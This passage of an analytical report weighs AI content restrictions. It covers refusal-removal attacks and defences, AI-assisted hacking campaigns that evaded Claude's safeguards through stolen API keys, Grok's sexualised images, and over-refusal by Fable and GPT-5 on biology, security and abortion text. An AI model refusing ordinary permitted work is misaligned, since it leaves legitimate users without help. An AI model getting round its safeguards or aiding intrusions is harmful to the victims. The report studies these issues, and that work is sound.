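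Developers can also try to make refusals harder to remove. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that a developer can add to a finished model in about two minutes. On one of Meta's Llama 3 models, it cut the success rate of an automated removal tool from 88.7% to 18%, but attackers who adapted to the defence still succeeded up to 65% of the time. The tests also assumed that attackers would not retrain the model and had no copy of the undefended original, so the method can do little for the many models already online.

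For gpt-oss, OpenAI instead assumed that its safeguards would fail and tested how bad the result would be. Wallace and colleagues acted as a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable, then trained it further in biology and hacking. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on nearly all of the company's own tests, and o3 was itself below the level OpenAI classes as high risk. In simulated network attacks, neither model succeeded without hints.

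The altered gpt-oss performed slightly better in biology than other open-weight models. Even this small lead may be exaggerated, since Wallace and colleagues did not give the other models the same extra training. They concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk, and OpenAI released it.

This reasoning assumes that a new model adds little danger if attackers already have a substitute that is nearly as good. It was sound for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if no single release makes a clear difference. Each new model also becomes a substitute that the next developer can cite to justify a release.

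## What recorded misuse shows about restrictions

To show that a restriction prevented real-world harm, researchers have to count the same kind of misuse before and after the restriction changed, and rule out other causes for any difference. The closest example is Grok, a chatbot whose owners tightened its restrictions in January 2026 after people used it to make millions of sexualised images. The evidence on cybercrime is weaker, because it comes from developers and covers only the misuse they caught. On self-harm and violence, developers have measured how chatbots answer, but not what happens to the people who read the answers.

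### Hackers whom Anthropic caught

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company caught using Claude in mid-September 2025. The group had Claude carry out attacks with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals, spies and a lone activist working in much the same way.

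The restrictions on Claude failed to stop several of these operations before they did damage. In the spring of 2026, a single French-speaking activist went after 42 targets, including European political parties, news organisations and their software suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of them. One set of stolen data contained about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

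A refusal did make some difference in one propaganda operation. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the operator turned to stories citing anonymous sources. The propaganda continued, but the refusal may have protected the people the operator wanted to name.

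Another group spent days trying to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It attacked about thirty AI companies and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed. This was a success for Anthropic's access controls rather than for restrictions on the model's answers.

Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which is the best sign that strict filters work. All the hackers in its report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus. But Fable became public only on June 9, so it was available for at most twelve of the roughly 39 weeks the report covers, and Anthropic suspended it for part of that time. Mythos went only to vetted organisations. Hackers may also have tried Fable, found it unhelpful and gone back to Opus, in which case the filters moved the misuse to a weaker model. Or some may have used Fable without getting caught.

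### What a count of bans leaves out

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules, which it found through automated checks and its own investigations. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware. The share may well be lower among all hackers, including those Anthropic didn't catch, because malware is probably easier to recognise than an ordinary-looking email written for fraud.

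The total of 832 bans is just as hard to interpret. It implies that hackers used about 1,040 accounts if Anthropic catches 80% of them, but more than 16,000 if it catches 5%.

Recorded misuse can rise even when actual misuse falls, because a new filter often improves detection as well as blocking. If a filter cut the number of accounts misusing a model from 1,000 to 500 and raised the share the developer caught from 20% to 50%, the published number of bans would rise by a quarter, from 200 to 250, even though misuse had halved.

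Anthropic also says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse", since it chose the most notable and novel ones. They show what attackers can do, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often restrictions fail, because a selection like this would leave out attackers who gave up after a few refusals.

Tips from outsiders are one way to estimate how much misuse a developer misses. Anthropic first learned of the operation in the Central African Republic from a group that investigates Russian influence there. If outsiders reported 20 operations and the company had already found 15 of them, it could reasonably guess that it catches about three quarters. That estimate would be too high if the company and the outsiders tended to notice the same careless operators. Such an estimate would be more informative than the number of bans.

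Stolen access makes misuse even harder to detect. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software connect to Claude. The activist mixed the attacks in with the real customers' traffic. Banning the account in such a case punishes the customer whose keys were stolen. Anthropic also reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. A criminal could therefore get around the filters by stealing access from a vetted hospital with poor security.

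### Better answers to people in distress

Restrictions on conversations about suicide have a different purpose, because the person asking is usually the one at risk. In October 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, to recognise distress more reliably and direct people towards help. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the update. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that unwanted answers about suicide and self-harm fell by 65% in real use.

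OpenAI also tested the model on conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In one set of more than 1,000 about self-harm and suicide, the share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives scores for a wider range of subjects, with 1 as the best possible:

| Subject of the test | August 2025 model | October 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
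| Suicidal or self-harm intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| Other mental health emergencies | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The two largest gains are in subjects that OpenAI was only then adding to its standard tests. The August model scored badly on them partly because nobody had trained it to meet that standard. The gain on suicidal intent is smaller but easier to trust, because OpenAI had worked on that subject for longer.

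Clinicians also disagree about what a good answer is. When OpenAI asked them to judge the model's replies, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A model can follow OpenAI's guidelines almost perfectly and still give answers that many psychiatrists would consider wrong.

The independent evidence from this period predates the update. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds* describes a study in the journal *Psychiatric Services* in which ChatGPT directly answered high-risk questions 78% of the time. The journal published the study on August 26, 2025, the same day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT was responsible. Asking the October model the same questions would have provided an independent check on OpenAI's figures.

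None of these numbers measures whether fewer people came to harm. A person who gets a kind reply and a helpline number may call it, ignore it or look for information elsewhere. A cold refusal might make someone feel more alone. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. Even a small effect of the model's replies on what these people do next, good or bad, would matter a great deal.

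Measuring that effect would be very hard. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in 10,000 of these people would seriously injure themselves in the following weeks, and that better answers would reduce this by a fifth. A randomised trial would need about 3.5 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A service with a billion weekly users would see only about 1.5 million such people in a week. It would also be unethical to give half of them answers that OpenAI believes are worse. It would be more practical to compare two versions that clinicians consider equally good, and to count something more common, such as calls to a helpline.

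### Blocking an answer and reporting a person

A block stops one answer, usually within seconds and without involving another person. Developers also use filters to find people whose behavior deserves a closer look, which can work even if each request seems harmless. For example, someone might ask about a politician's schedule on Monday and the range of a rifle on Thursday, and a filter that judges each question separately could reasonably allow both.

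OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company handles possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff review it in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If OpenAI sees an imminent and credible risk to others, it notifies the police. If reviewers see signs of acute distress in a teenager, it may also alert parents who have linked their account to the teenager's.

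Reporting users to the police may stop an attack that someone could keep planning without the chatbot after a refusal. But mistakes can also do more harm. If a filter wrongly blocks a novelist's question about a shooting, the novelist only loses an answer, but if reviewers misjudge the same question, the police may turn up at the door. Detection also requires strangers to read private conversations, which might discourage people in trouble from talking at all.

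A person whom a developer refuses or bans may move to an open-weight model on their own computer, where no company can see what they ask. So it could sometimes be safer to let a suspicious user continue and give them harmless answers than to close the account. But that decision would be hard to defend if the answers turned out to be more harmful than the company thought.

OpenAI has also tried to make the model itself detect patterns. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. In internal tests that spread the signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases involving suicide or self-harm. These gains are difficult to judge without the starting rates, because an improvement of 52% could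 mean a rise from 20% to about 30% or from 60% to about 91%.

OpenAI's account of its work on violence doesn't include the number of bans or police referrals. Those figures would help, but they wouldn't show how many attacks the company had prevented, since most people who make threats never act on them. The effect of stopping propaganda is hard to measure for the same reason. Anthropic shut down a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites, which had published at least 8,913 articles. It says it did so before the network could build a real audience, but also observes that influence operations often fail to build one anyway.

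### The Grok images

Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can mention Grok's account in a reply to someone else's post, and it answers in public. In December 2025 xAI rolled out image editing, and people began asking Grok to undress women in photos the women had posted, without their consent. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. AI Forensics, a European research group, found that simple requests worked and users did not need to get around any safeguard.

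Around January 8, X limited Grok's image generation on its network to paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that on January 14, X announced measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images. Only the second restriction is a content restriction, because the first reduced the number of people who could make images of any kind.

Because Grok posted its images publicly, outsiders could count them. The *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) provides one large count, based on data on X posts and automated image analysis. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) compares samples from before and after the paywall. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) studies the following months in much more detail.

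| Dates | Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 22–30 | Conger and colleagues | All images Grok posted | 311,762 |
| December 31–January 8 | Conger and colleagues | All images Grok posted | More than 4.4 million |
| December 31–January 8 | Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million (41%) |
| December 25–January 1 | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | 53% |
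| January 13–14 | AI Forensics | Images of people in minimal clothing | Under 10% |
| February 19–March 27 | Fontana and colleagues | Image conversations in which a user requested a sexualised image of a real person and Grok complied | 2.94% to 3.05% |

The 53% and 3% figures measure different things, so they do not show a fall from one to the other. Different definitions can produce very different percentages. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% of Grok's images from almost the same days as the *Times* count were sexualised, compared with the newspaper's 41%, partly because the Center also counted images of men and children. Fontana and colleagues used a narrower test than either, and say they have no comparable figures from before the restrictions.

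The two AI Forensics samples are the best comparison because the same group measured the same thing both times. The share of images showing people in minimal clothing fell from 53% to 10% in about two weeks, a drop of more than four fifths. The total number of images was also falling, so the number of sexualised images must have dropped even more sharply. If Grok produced half as many images as before, for example, it would have produced about 91% fewer sexualised ones.

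The paywall could explain part of the fall in the share, if paying users made such requests less often. Verified users, who mostly pay for X, accounted for 22% of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards. For this change alone to bring the share down to 10%, the share before the paywall would have had to be 10% among verified users and about 65% among everyone else. Such a large gap is possible but seems unlikely.

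The fall may also have had other causes. Musk warned on January 3 that people who made illegal content would face consequences. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on January 12, and Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok the same day. Some users may have stopped because they were frightened, and others because they lost interest. AI Forensics also measured the fall just before X announced its second restriction. It infers that X had already added some safeguards, which is plausible, but X has not said when it did so.

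X's restrictions did not apply to Grok's separate app and website. In the second half of January, nine Reuters reporters submitted photos of themselves and one another to the Grok chatbot and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reports that Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 when the reporters tried again about two weeks later, a drop small enough to be chance. Conger and colleagues found that, over the same weeks, Grok's public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. This contrast suggests that the restrictions had an effect, because fear of the law or boredom might reduce the number of requests but would not make Grok ignore the ones it still received.

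The Grok case provides stronger causal evidence than the hacking or self-harm cases. The change and its rough timing are known, outsiders could see the results, and an unrestricted version from the same company kept complying. The harm also follows more directly from the model's answer. A hacker who gets help from Claude still has to break into something, while a sexualised picture posted under a woman's own photo has already humiliated her, so blocking the picture prevents at least that harm.

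The restrictions still left plenty of abuse. Fontana and colleagues confirmed 1,526 cases in a sample of about 50,000 conversations in which Grok made an image, although in 57 of them the user claimed to be the person in the picture. About 23% of the people depicted seemed to be private individuals, a rough figure because the model that sorted them was often wrong. Nine users accounted for 20% of the cases. Banning them might have prevented those cases without blocking anyone else's requests, assuming they didn't come back under other names.

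Restrictions on generating new images also don't remove those already posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's sample were still accessible on X on January 15.

### Whether the abuse moved elsewhere

Some people who could no longer make these images on X probably used Grok's app or another tool instead, but nobody has measured how many. The closest evidence comes from earlier, in spring 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. Within a week, MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such material, shut down after losing a service provider.

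Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for effects of the law and the closure on three other sites. They used synthetic control, a method that combines trends in unaffected categories, here other kinds of pornography on the same sites, to predict what would have happened without the law or the closure. Deepfake activity afterwards was at or above the predicted level on all three sites. On one of them, the rise had started before the closure, so the closure can't have caused all of it.

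These results suggest that committed users move elsewhere when a site closes. They do not show that the total number of posts stayed the same, because the posts on MrDeepfakes had disappeared. People who visit a specialist forum are also likely to be more determined than people who make a cruel joke on a social network. According to Conger and colleagues, MrDeepfakes hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023, while Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Videos take more work than images, but tools for making fake nudes had been available for years, and nothing on this scale had happened before. Most of the people involved seem to have done it because it was easy, free and in front of them, and many would probably not have looked for another tool.

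Other companies' experience fits this explanation. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama all declined the Reuters reporters' requests. The Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* notes that ChatGPT and Google's image generator Nano Banana have been far less visibly abused, and takes this as a sign that even basic safeguards help. But neither tool automatically posts its pictures under the victim's photo, so some abuse may have gone unseen.

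Better evidence may come from Ofcom, which has used its legal powers to obtain a large amount of information from X. With records of when each safeguard took effect and how many requests Grok refused each day, researchers could separate the effect of the filters from that of the paywall. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the case was still open on October 14, with no finding on whether X had broken the law.

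## What restrictions cost legitimate users

When a chatbot refuses to undress a stranger's photo, honest users lose almost nothing. They can lose a lot when it refuses to look for a flaw in a piece of software, because the person asking may want to fix the flaw before a criminal finds it. A biologist working on a vaccine is in a similar position. If a filter blocks these people, some harm that they would have prevented goes ahead, and an estimate of the filter's benefit should subtract it:

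net harm prevented = P − n · b · g · V

P is the harm the filter prevents by stopping attackers. n is the number of legitimate users whose work would prevent harm, and b is the share of them the filter blocks. g is how much being blocked lowers a user's chance of success, and V is the harm each success would prevent.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hospitals want to use a model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and that this would cut each hospital's yearly chance of a serious attack from 5% to 4%. A filter that blocks 40% of the hospitals would lead to 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 4 attacks a year that the model would have helped prevent. If the filter also stops 10 attacks a year by denying criminals the model, there are 6 fewer attacks overall. But if most of the criminals switch to another model and the filter stops only 3, there is one more attack a year than there would be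 without it.

Blocked defenders can also switch models, which makes g smaller, but a hospital may need weeks of approvals before it can use a new one.

### How an average can hide a whole profession

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback to Claude Opus 4.8, but this is weak evidence about how often fallbacks affected any particular group. If 4% of sessions were about biology or computer security and all of them triggered a fallback, while only 1% of the others did, the overall fallback rate would be 0.04 × 100% + 0.96 × 1% = 4.96%. More than 95% of sessions would still have no fallback, even though biologists and security workers could never use Fable for a whole session of their own work.

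The average can also improve for a bad reason, since biologists who give up on Fable no longer add any fallbacks to the count.

Independent tests show how uneven the burden was. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* collects results from several groups, including Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful work. Vals AI scored Fable once with Opus answering whatever Fable refused, and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

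| Test of Fable 5 | Opus answers refused questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score barely changed, but the science score fell by nearly 38 percentage points to 55.56%, moving from second place to 94th. That drop is the share of science questions that Fable refused and Opus then answered correctly. Someone using Anthropic's app would have received those answers from Opus, so the drop exaggerates what that person lost. A programmer who connected to Fable directly and hadn't switched on the fallback to Opus would have received no answer to those questions.

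The fallback works less well on long tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, in which models do long tasks on their own, the filters interrupted about 35% of tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. These were different tasks, so the filters may not explain the whole gap.

Vals AI reported that Fable refused almost all questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on only about 8% of the tasks in its broader index, mostly on science questions. Both results are compatible with Anthropic's 95% figure, because biology questions trigger fallbacks far more often than everyday conversations do.

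The filters also made testing harder. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, recorded switches from Fable to Opus in a separate log, so a tester who didn't check it could credit Fable with Opus's work. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* warned at launch that the public would not necessarily get the performance shown in the published scores.

### What counts as a false positive

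A fallback rate includes every request that the filters divert, even dangerous ones, while a false positive rate includes only the diverted requests that the developer considers harmless. Anthropic treats virology as dual-use and blocks it deliberately. If the filter blocks a vaccine researcher who asks Fable about growing a virus, the block would not count as a false positive, even though the researcher means no harm. A developer could therefore reduce its false positive rate to zero and still leave most virologists without help.

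Anthropic reasonably explains that it can't simply allow all beneficial biology work because some of it resembles harmful work. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The high blood pressure drug captopril came from research in which scientists isolated the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning to poison people could describe their work in much the same way.

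The lost help may be considerable. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, the same model with fewer filters, helped the company's protein designers do parts of their work about ten times faster. They found strong candidates for drug design for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. In blind comparisons, the company's scientists preferred Mythos's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. These are a developer's results for its own product, and a promising candidate still needs much more work before it can become a medicine. But the results suggest that biologists sent back to Opus lost useful help.

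### Fable's filters after launch

The fallback on "What is protein?" was easy to fix, and Understanding AI got a normal answer soon afterwards. Fixing the whole biology filter took until August. Before that, a nurse who asked Fable to explain a blood test would probably have got an answer from a weaker model.

After the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks, a user who asked typical questions and used to have 20 fallbacks a month could expect about three. Anthropic did not publish the underlying rates. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* described the same 85% as a reduction for harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The revision thus mostly helped patients and students, but Anthropic acknowledged in August that Fable still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Later in August, Anthropic offered scientists 10,000 free or discounted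 subscriptions (*Expanding our support for scientists*, 2026), but these did not lift the filters.

Fable returned from its suspension on July 1 with a new cybersecurity filter. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. In June, after complaints led it to make a hidden restriction visible, Anthropic had also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives as it refined its filters.

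With Fable 5.1 in September, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. Part of this reduction came from the new permission to look for flaws in source code, which helps users but doesn't show that the filters had become more accurate. Fable 5.1 still handed over requests to write exploits, to run penetration tests (testing a system by attacking it), or to look for flaws in compiled programs, whose source code may not be available.

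Comparing Fable with Mythos gives a rough measure of how much the remaining filters reduce performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the gap on a test of scientific computing was less than one point by November, with Fable 5.2 at 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 at 75.3%. But that report's comparison includes only Mythos's scores for cybersecurity and protein design, where the filters probably make the most difference.

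### Refusals to repeat an encyclopedia

Some refusals have little to do with weapons or hacking. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text, which was already public and neutral in tone, so nearly every refusal was needless. Refusals were rare overall but clustered around contested subjects. DeepSeek often refused text on topics that are politically sensitive in China, while OpenAI's systems did not.

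In early September 2025, GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion. Around the same time, Texas legislators passed a bill that would let people sue anyone who sends abortion drugs by mail. Dai and colleagues suggest investigating the timing further but do not claim that the bill caused the change. Women looking for medical information are the people most likely to encounter such a refusal, and some of them have little time to look elsewhere.

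The study is limited because few people ask a chatbot to recite Wikipedia, and a model that refuses to copy an article on abortion pills might still answer a question about them. Dai and colleagues cite earlier audits in which moderation systems wrongly flagged text about people's identities more often than other text. If chatbots show the same pattern, they will refuse minority users more often than other users who ask about their own lives.

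These refusals are harder to defend than Fable's. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article prevents almost no harm, so P is close to zero and even a small inconvenience to users outweighs the benefit. Blocking a virology question might, very occasionally, prevent a catastrophe, which can justify many false positives.

### Who gets the less restricted model

The main remedy for blocked professionals is trusted access, in which a provider loosens restrictions for users it has vetted. A penetration tester and a criminal may make the same request, and a filter based only on the request can't distinguish them. The request is much less worrying if the provider knows that the tester works for a reputable firm and has the system owner's permission.

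In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to only about 50 organisations, under Project Glasswing. Within two months, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. When Mythos 5 came out a week later, existing partners could upgrade to it.

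This was a sensible place to start, but it left out nearly everyone who would need the tools. Anthropic expected that "hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers, and maintainers" would need the most advanced ones. If the number were only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 partners would be one in a thousand of them.

A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, offered vetted security workers Opus and Sonnet models with looser filters. It could be quick. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Claude blocked in the morning and Anthropic approved the same afternoon. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) added Mythos to the scheme and divided it into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules:

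| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

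Anthropic makes the decisions, and it reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. It can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its rules. Approved users may still run into refusals for work their tier allows.

Independent researchers can get Defense Access with a paid account and government photo ID, but they can't apply for the tier that covers writing exploits, however skilled they are. A small testing firm needs a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently published flaw. If it has neither, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, and a talented newcomer might have none of these.

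The security requirements exclude other legitimate users. Even for Defense Access, an organisation must use multi-factor authentication and replace its access keys at least every seven days, and the rules become stricter on December 15. These rules guard against stolen access, but a small hospital with one overworked technician may struggle to comply, even though it probably needs the help more than a bank does.

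Access has also depended on nationality. After the suspension in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to US organisations that the government had approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was also available only to US organisations, so a water company in Portugal could not have used it, however good its security was. Anthropic said it was working with the government to add foreign partners.

Biologists waited longer than security workers for trusted access. Anthropic promised it to them when it launched Fable in June, but in September it had enrolled only the first participants, in partnership with the US government. By late November researchers could apply for access to Mythos 5.2. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower and accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, although OpenAI acknowledges that its usual safeguards "can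 create high friction for some researchers".

### Giving people the result instead of the model

Developers can help some of the legitimate users they exclude from a restricted model without vetting each one. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run Mythos in the background and return only a specific result, such as a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer never writes instructions for Mythos, so a criminal who signs up can't directly ask it to build an attack. A list of flaws in someone else's software would still help that criminal, so Anthropic's own scanning product is meant only for code the customer owns.

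Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. In October it began offering open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. The scans could reach volunteers who would never fill in an application, but this approach only helps with tasks that someone has built a product for.

These volunteers may need help fixing flaws more than help finding them. When it announced the free scans, Anthropic (2026) wrote that despite Glasswing's discoveries, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*, cites experts who consider fixing flaws the bottleneck. A volunteer with 500 unread reports gains little from another, so blocking their search for new flaws does little harm for now, but blocking help with repairs would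 do much more. Anthropic says that its public models can patch known flaws without special access, so false positives hurt this volunteer most when they interrupt ordinary debugging.

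## Whether restrictions slow the developer's own progress

Content restrictions probably slow a developer's own progress very little, and they may even speed it up. Anthropic pays people to build filters, runs them on every request, and sometimes holds a model back until the filters are good enough. But its own researchers can use the model without filters, and the filters let it sell models that it might otherwise offer only to a few partners.

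### Work inside the company

Restrictions on public answers have almost no direct effect on the developer's own research. A company can switch the filters off for its staff and keep a version of the model without safeguards, such as the "helpful only" Mythos Preview. While Fable 5 was redirecting questions about proteins to a weaker model, Anthropic's own protein designers could use Mythos 5. Fable also limits help with building frontier AI, but that restriction applies to outsiders.

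Anthropic's internal use of Claude seems to have grown quickly. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness. The fund estimates that Anthropic accounts for roughly a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026, and that more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments and its own use of Claude. These are an investor's estimates and could be quite inaccurate. If they are even roughly right, most of Anthropic's computing power goes to work that the public filters don't affect.

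### Effects on general ability

Refusal training could still slow research if it made the model worse at other tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that training OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on human ratings lowered its scores on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation. They greatly reduced this tax by mixing ordinary pre-training text into that training.

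A year later, OpenAI's exam results no longer showed this loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exam questions as 73.7% before human-feedback training and 74.0% after it. However, the probability GPT-4 gave to an answer closely matched its chance of being right before the training, and much less closely afterwards.

Both results are old, and they cover human-feedback training as a whole, so gains from learning to follow instructions could hide losses from learning to refuse. The evidence on newer models is less direct. When Wallace and colleagues removed nearly all of gpt-oss's refusals in 2025, the model did not become less capable, so its abilities did not depend on the refusals. Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a coding test, but the two share an underlying model, so the gap probably comes from Fable's filters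 rather than its training.

A better test would take one current model, with and without refusal training, and compare how well each version does the programming and experiments that AI researchers do. No one has published such a test, so refusal training could either help or hurt this work, though the effect looks small. A drop in performance would also matter less for research than for sales, because a company that found a large drop could let its staff use the version without refusals.

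### Staff and computing power

Building safeguards takes skilled people away from making models more capable, which slows progress. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that in recent months Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. Most came from the teams that train models or make them run efficiently. The company is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Only some of these people will work on content restrictions, since the moves also cover separate work such as protecting models from theft.

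How much this slows research depends on how much each extra researcher adds. Suppose a company has 1,000 people improving its models and moves 100 of them to filters. If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, the company would be about 36 days behind after a year. But large teams often get less from each additional person. If progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, the delay would be about 19 days. If only 25 of the 100 worked on filters, they would account for less than five of those 19 days. These numbers are invented, but they suggest a delay of days or weeks per year.

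A developer may recover some of the lost progress through hiring. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and has an obvious interest in making this claim, but Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, makes a similar argument about OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* quotes him as arguing that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers if it had not paused some of its work in August 2026.

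The compute that filters use is easier to estimate. Anthropic's latest filters add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run a model. If the leaked letter is accurate, serving customers takes less than 30% of the company's compute, so the filters use less than about 0.3% of the total. The 2025 filters added 23.7%, which would have been up to 7% of the total with the same split. These estimates leave out the compute Anthropic uses to train the filters and to attack them in tests.

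Anthropic (2026) similarly wrote, in a post about its safety policy, that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, which include the weapons filters, "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". It warned that the same might not be true of the stricter safeguards that more capable models would need. Its example, protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers, has little to do with restricting what the model will answer.

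In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) argues that the work of releasing a model to the public slows internal research. Besides filters, Patel lists user interfaces, secure arrangements with cloud companies, legal work, and extra training in skills such as making slides, which a company's own researchers hardly need. The argument seems right, but a company selling an unrestricted model would have to do most of this work too, so the restrictions account only for the slowdown from the work on filters.

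### Making a model fit to sell

Restrictions speed up progress if they allow a company to sell a model it would otherwise have kept back. The sales pay for chips and staff to build the next model. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a few partners, but stricter filters later allowed it to sell Fable 5, a model with comparable hacking skills, to everyone.

Suppose that sales to vetted partners would bring in $1 billion a year and sales to the public another $9 billion. If the company spends a third of its revenue on research, the filters add $3 billion a year to the research budget, ten times the cost of even a $300 million filter team. These figures are also invented, and they assume that the company would have withheld the model from the public without filters. A less cautious company might have sold it unfiltered, in which case the filters add nothing to revenue and drive away customers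 such as the biologists who couldn't use Fable for their work.

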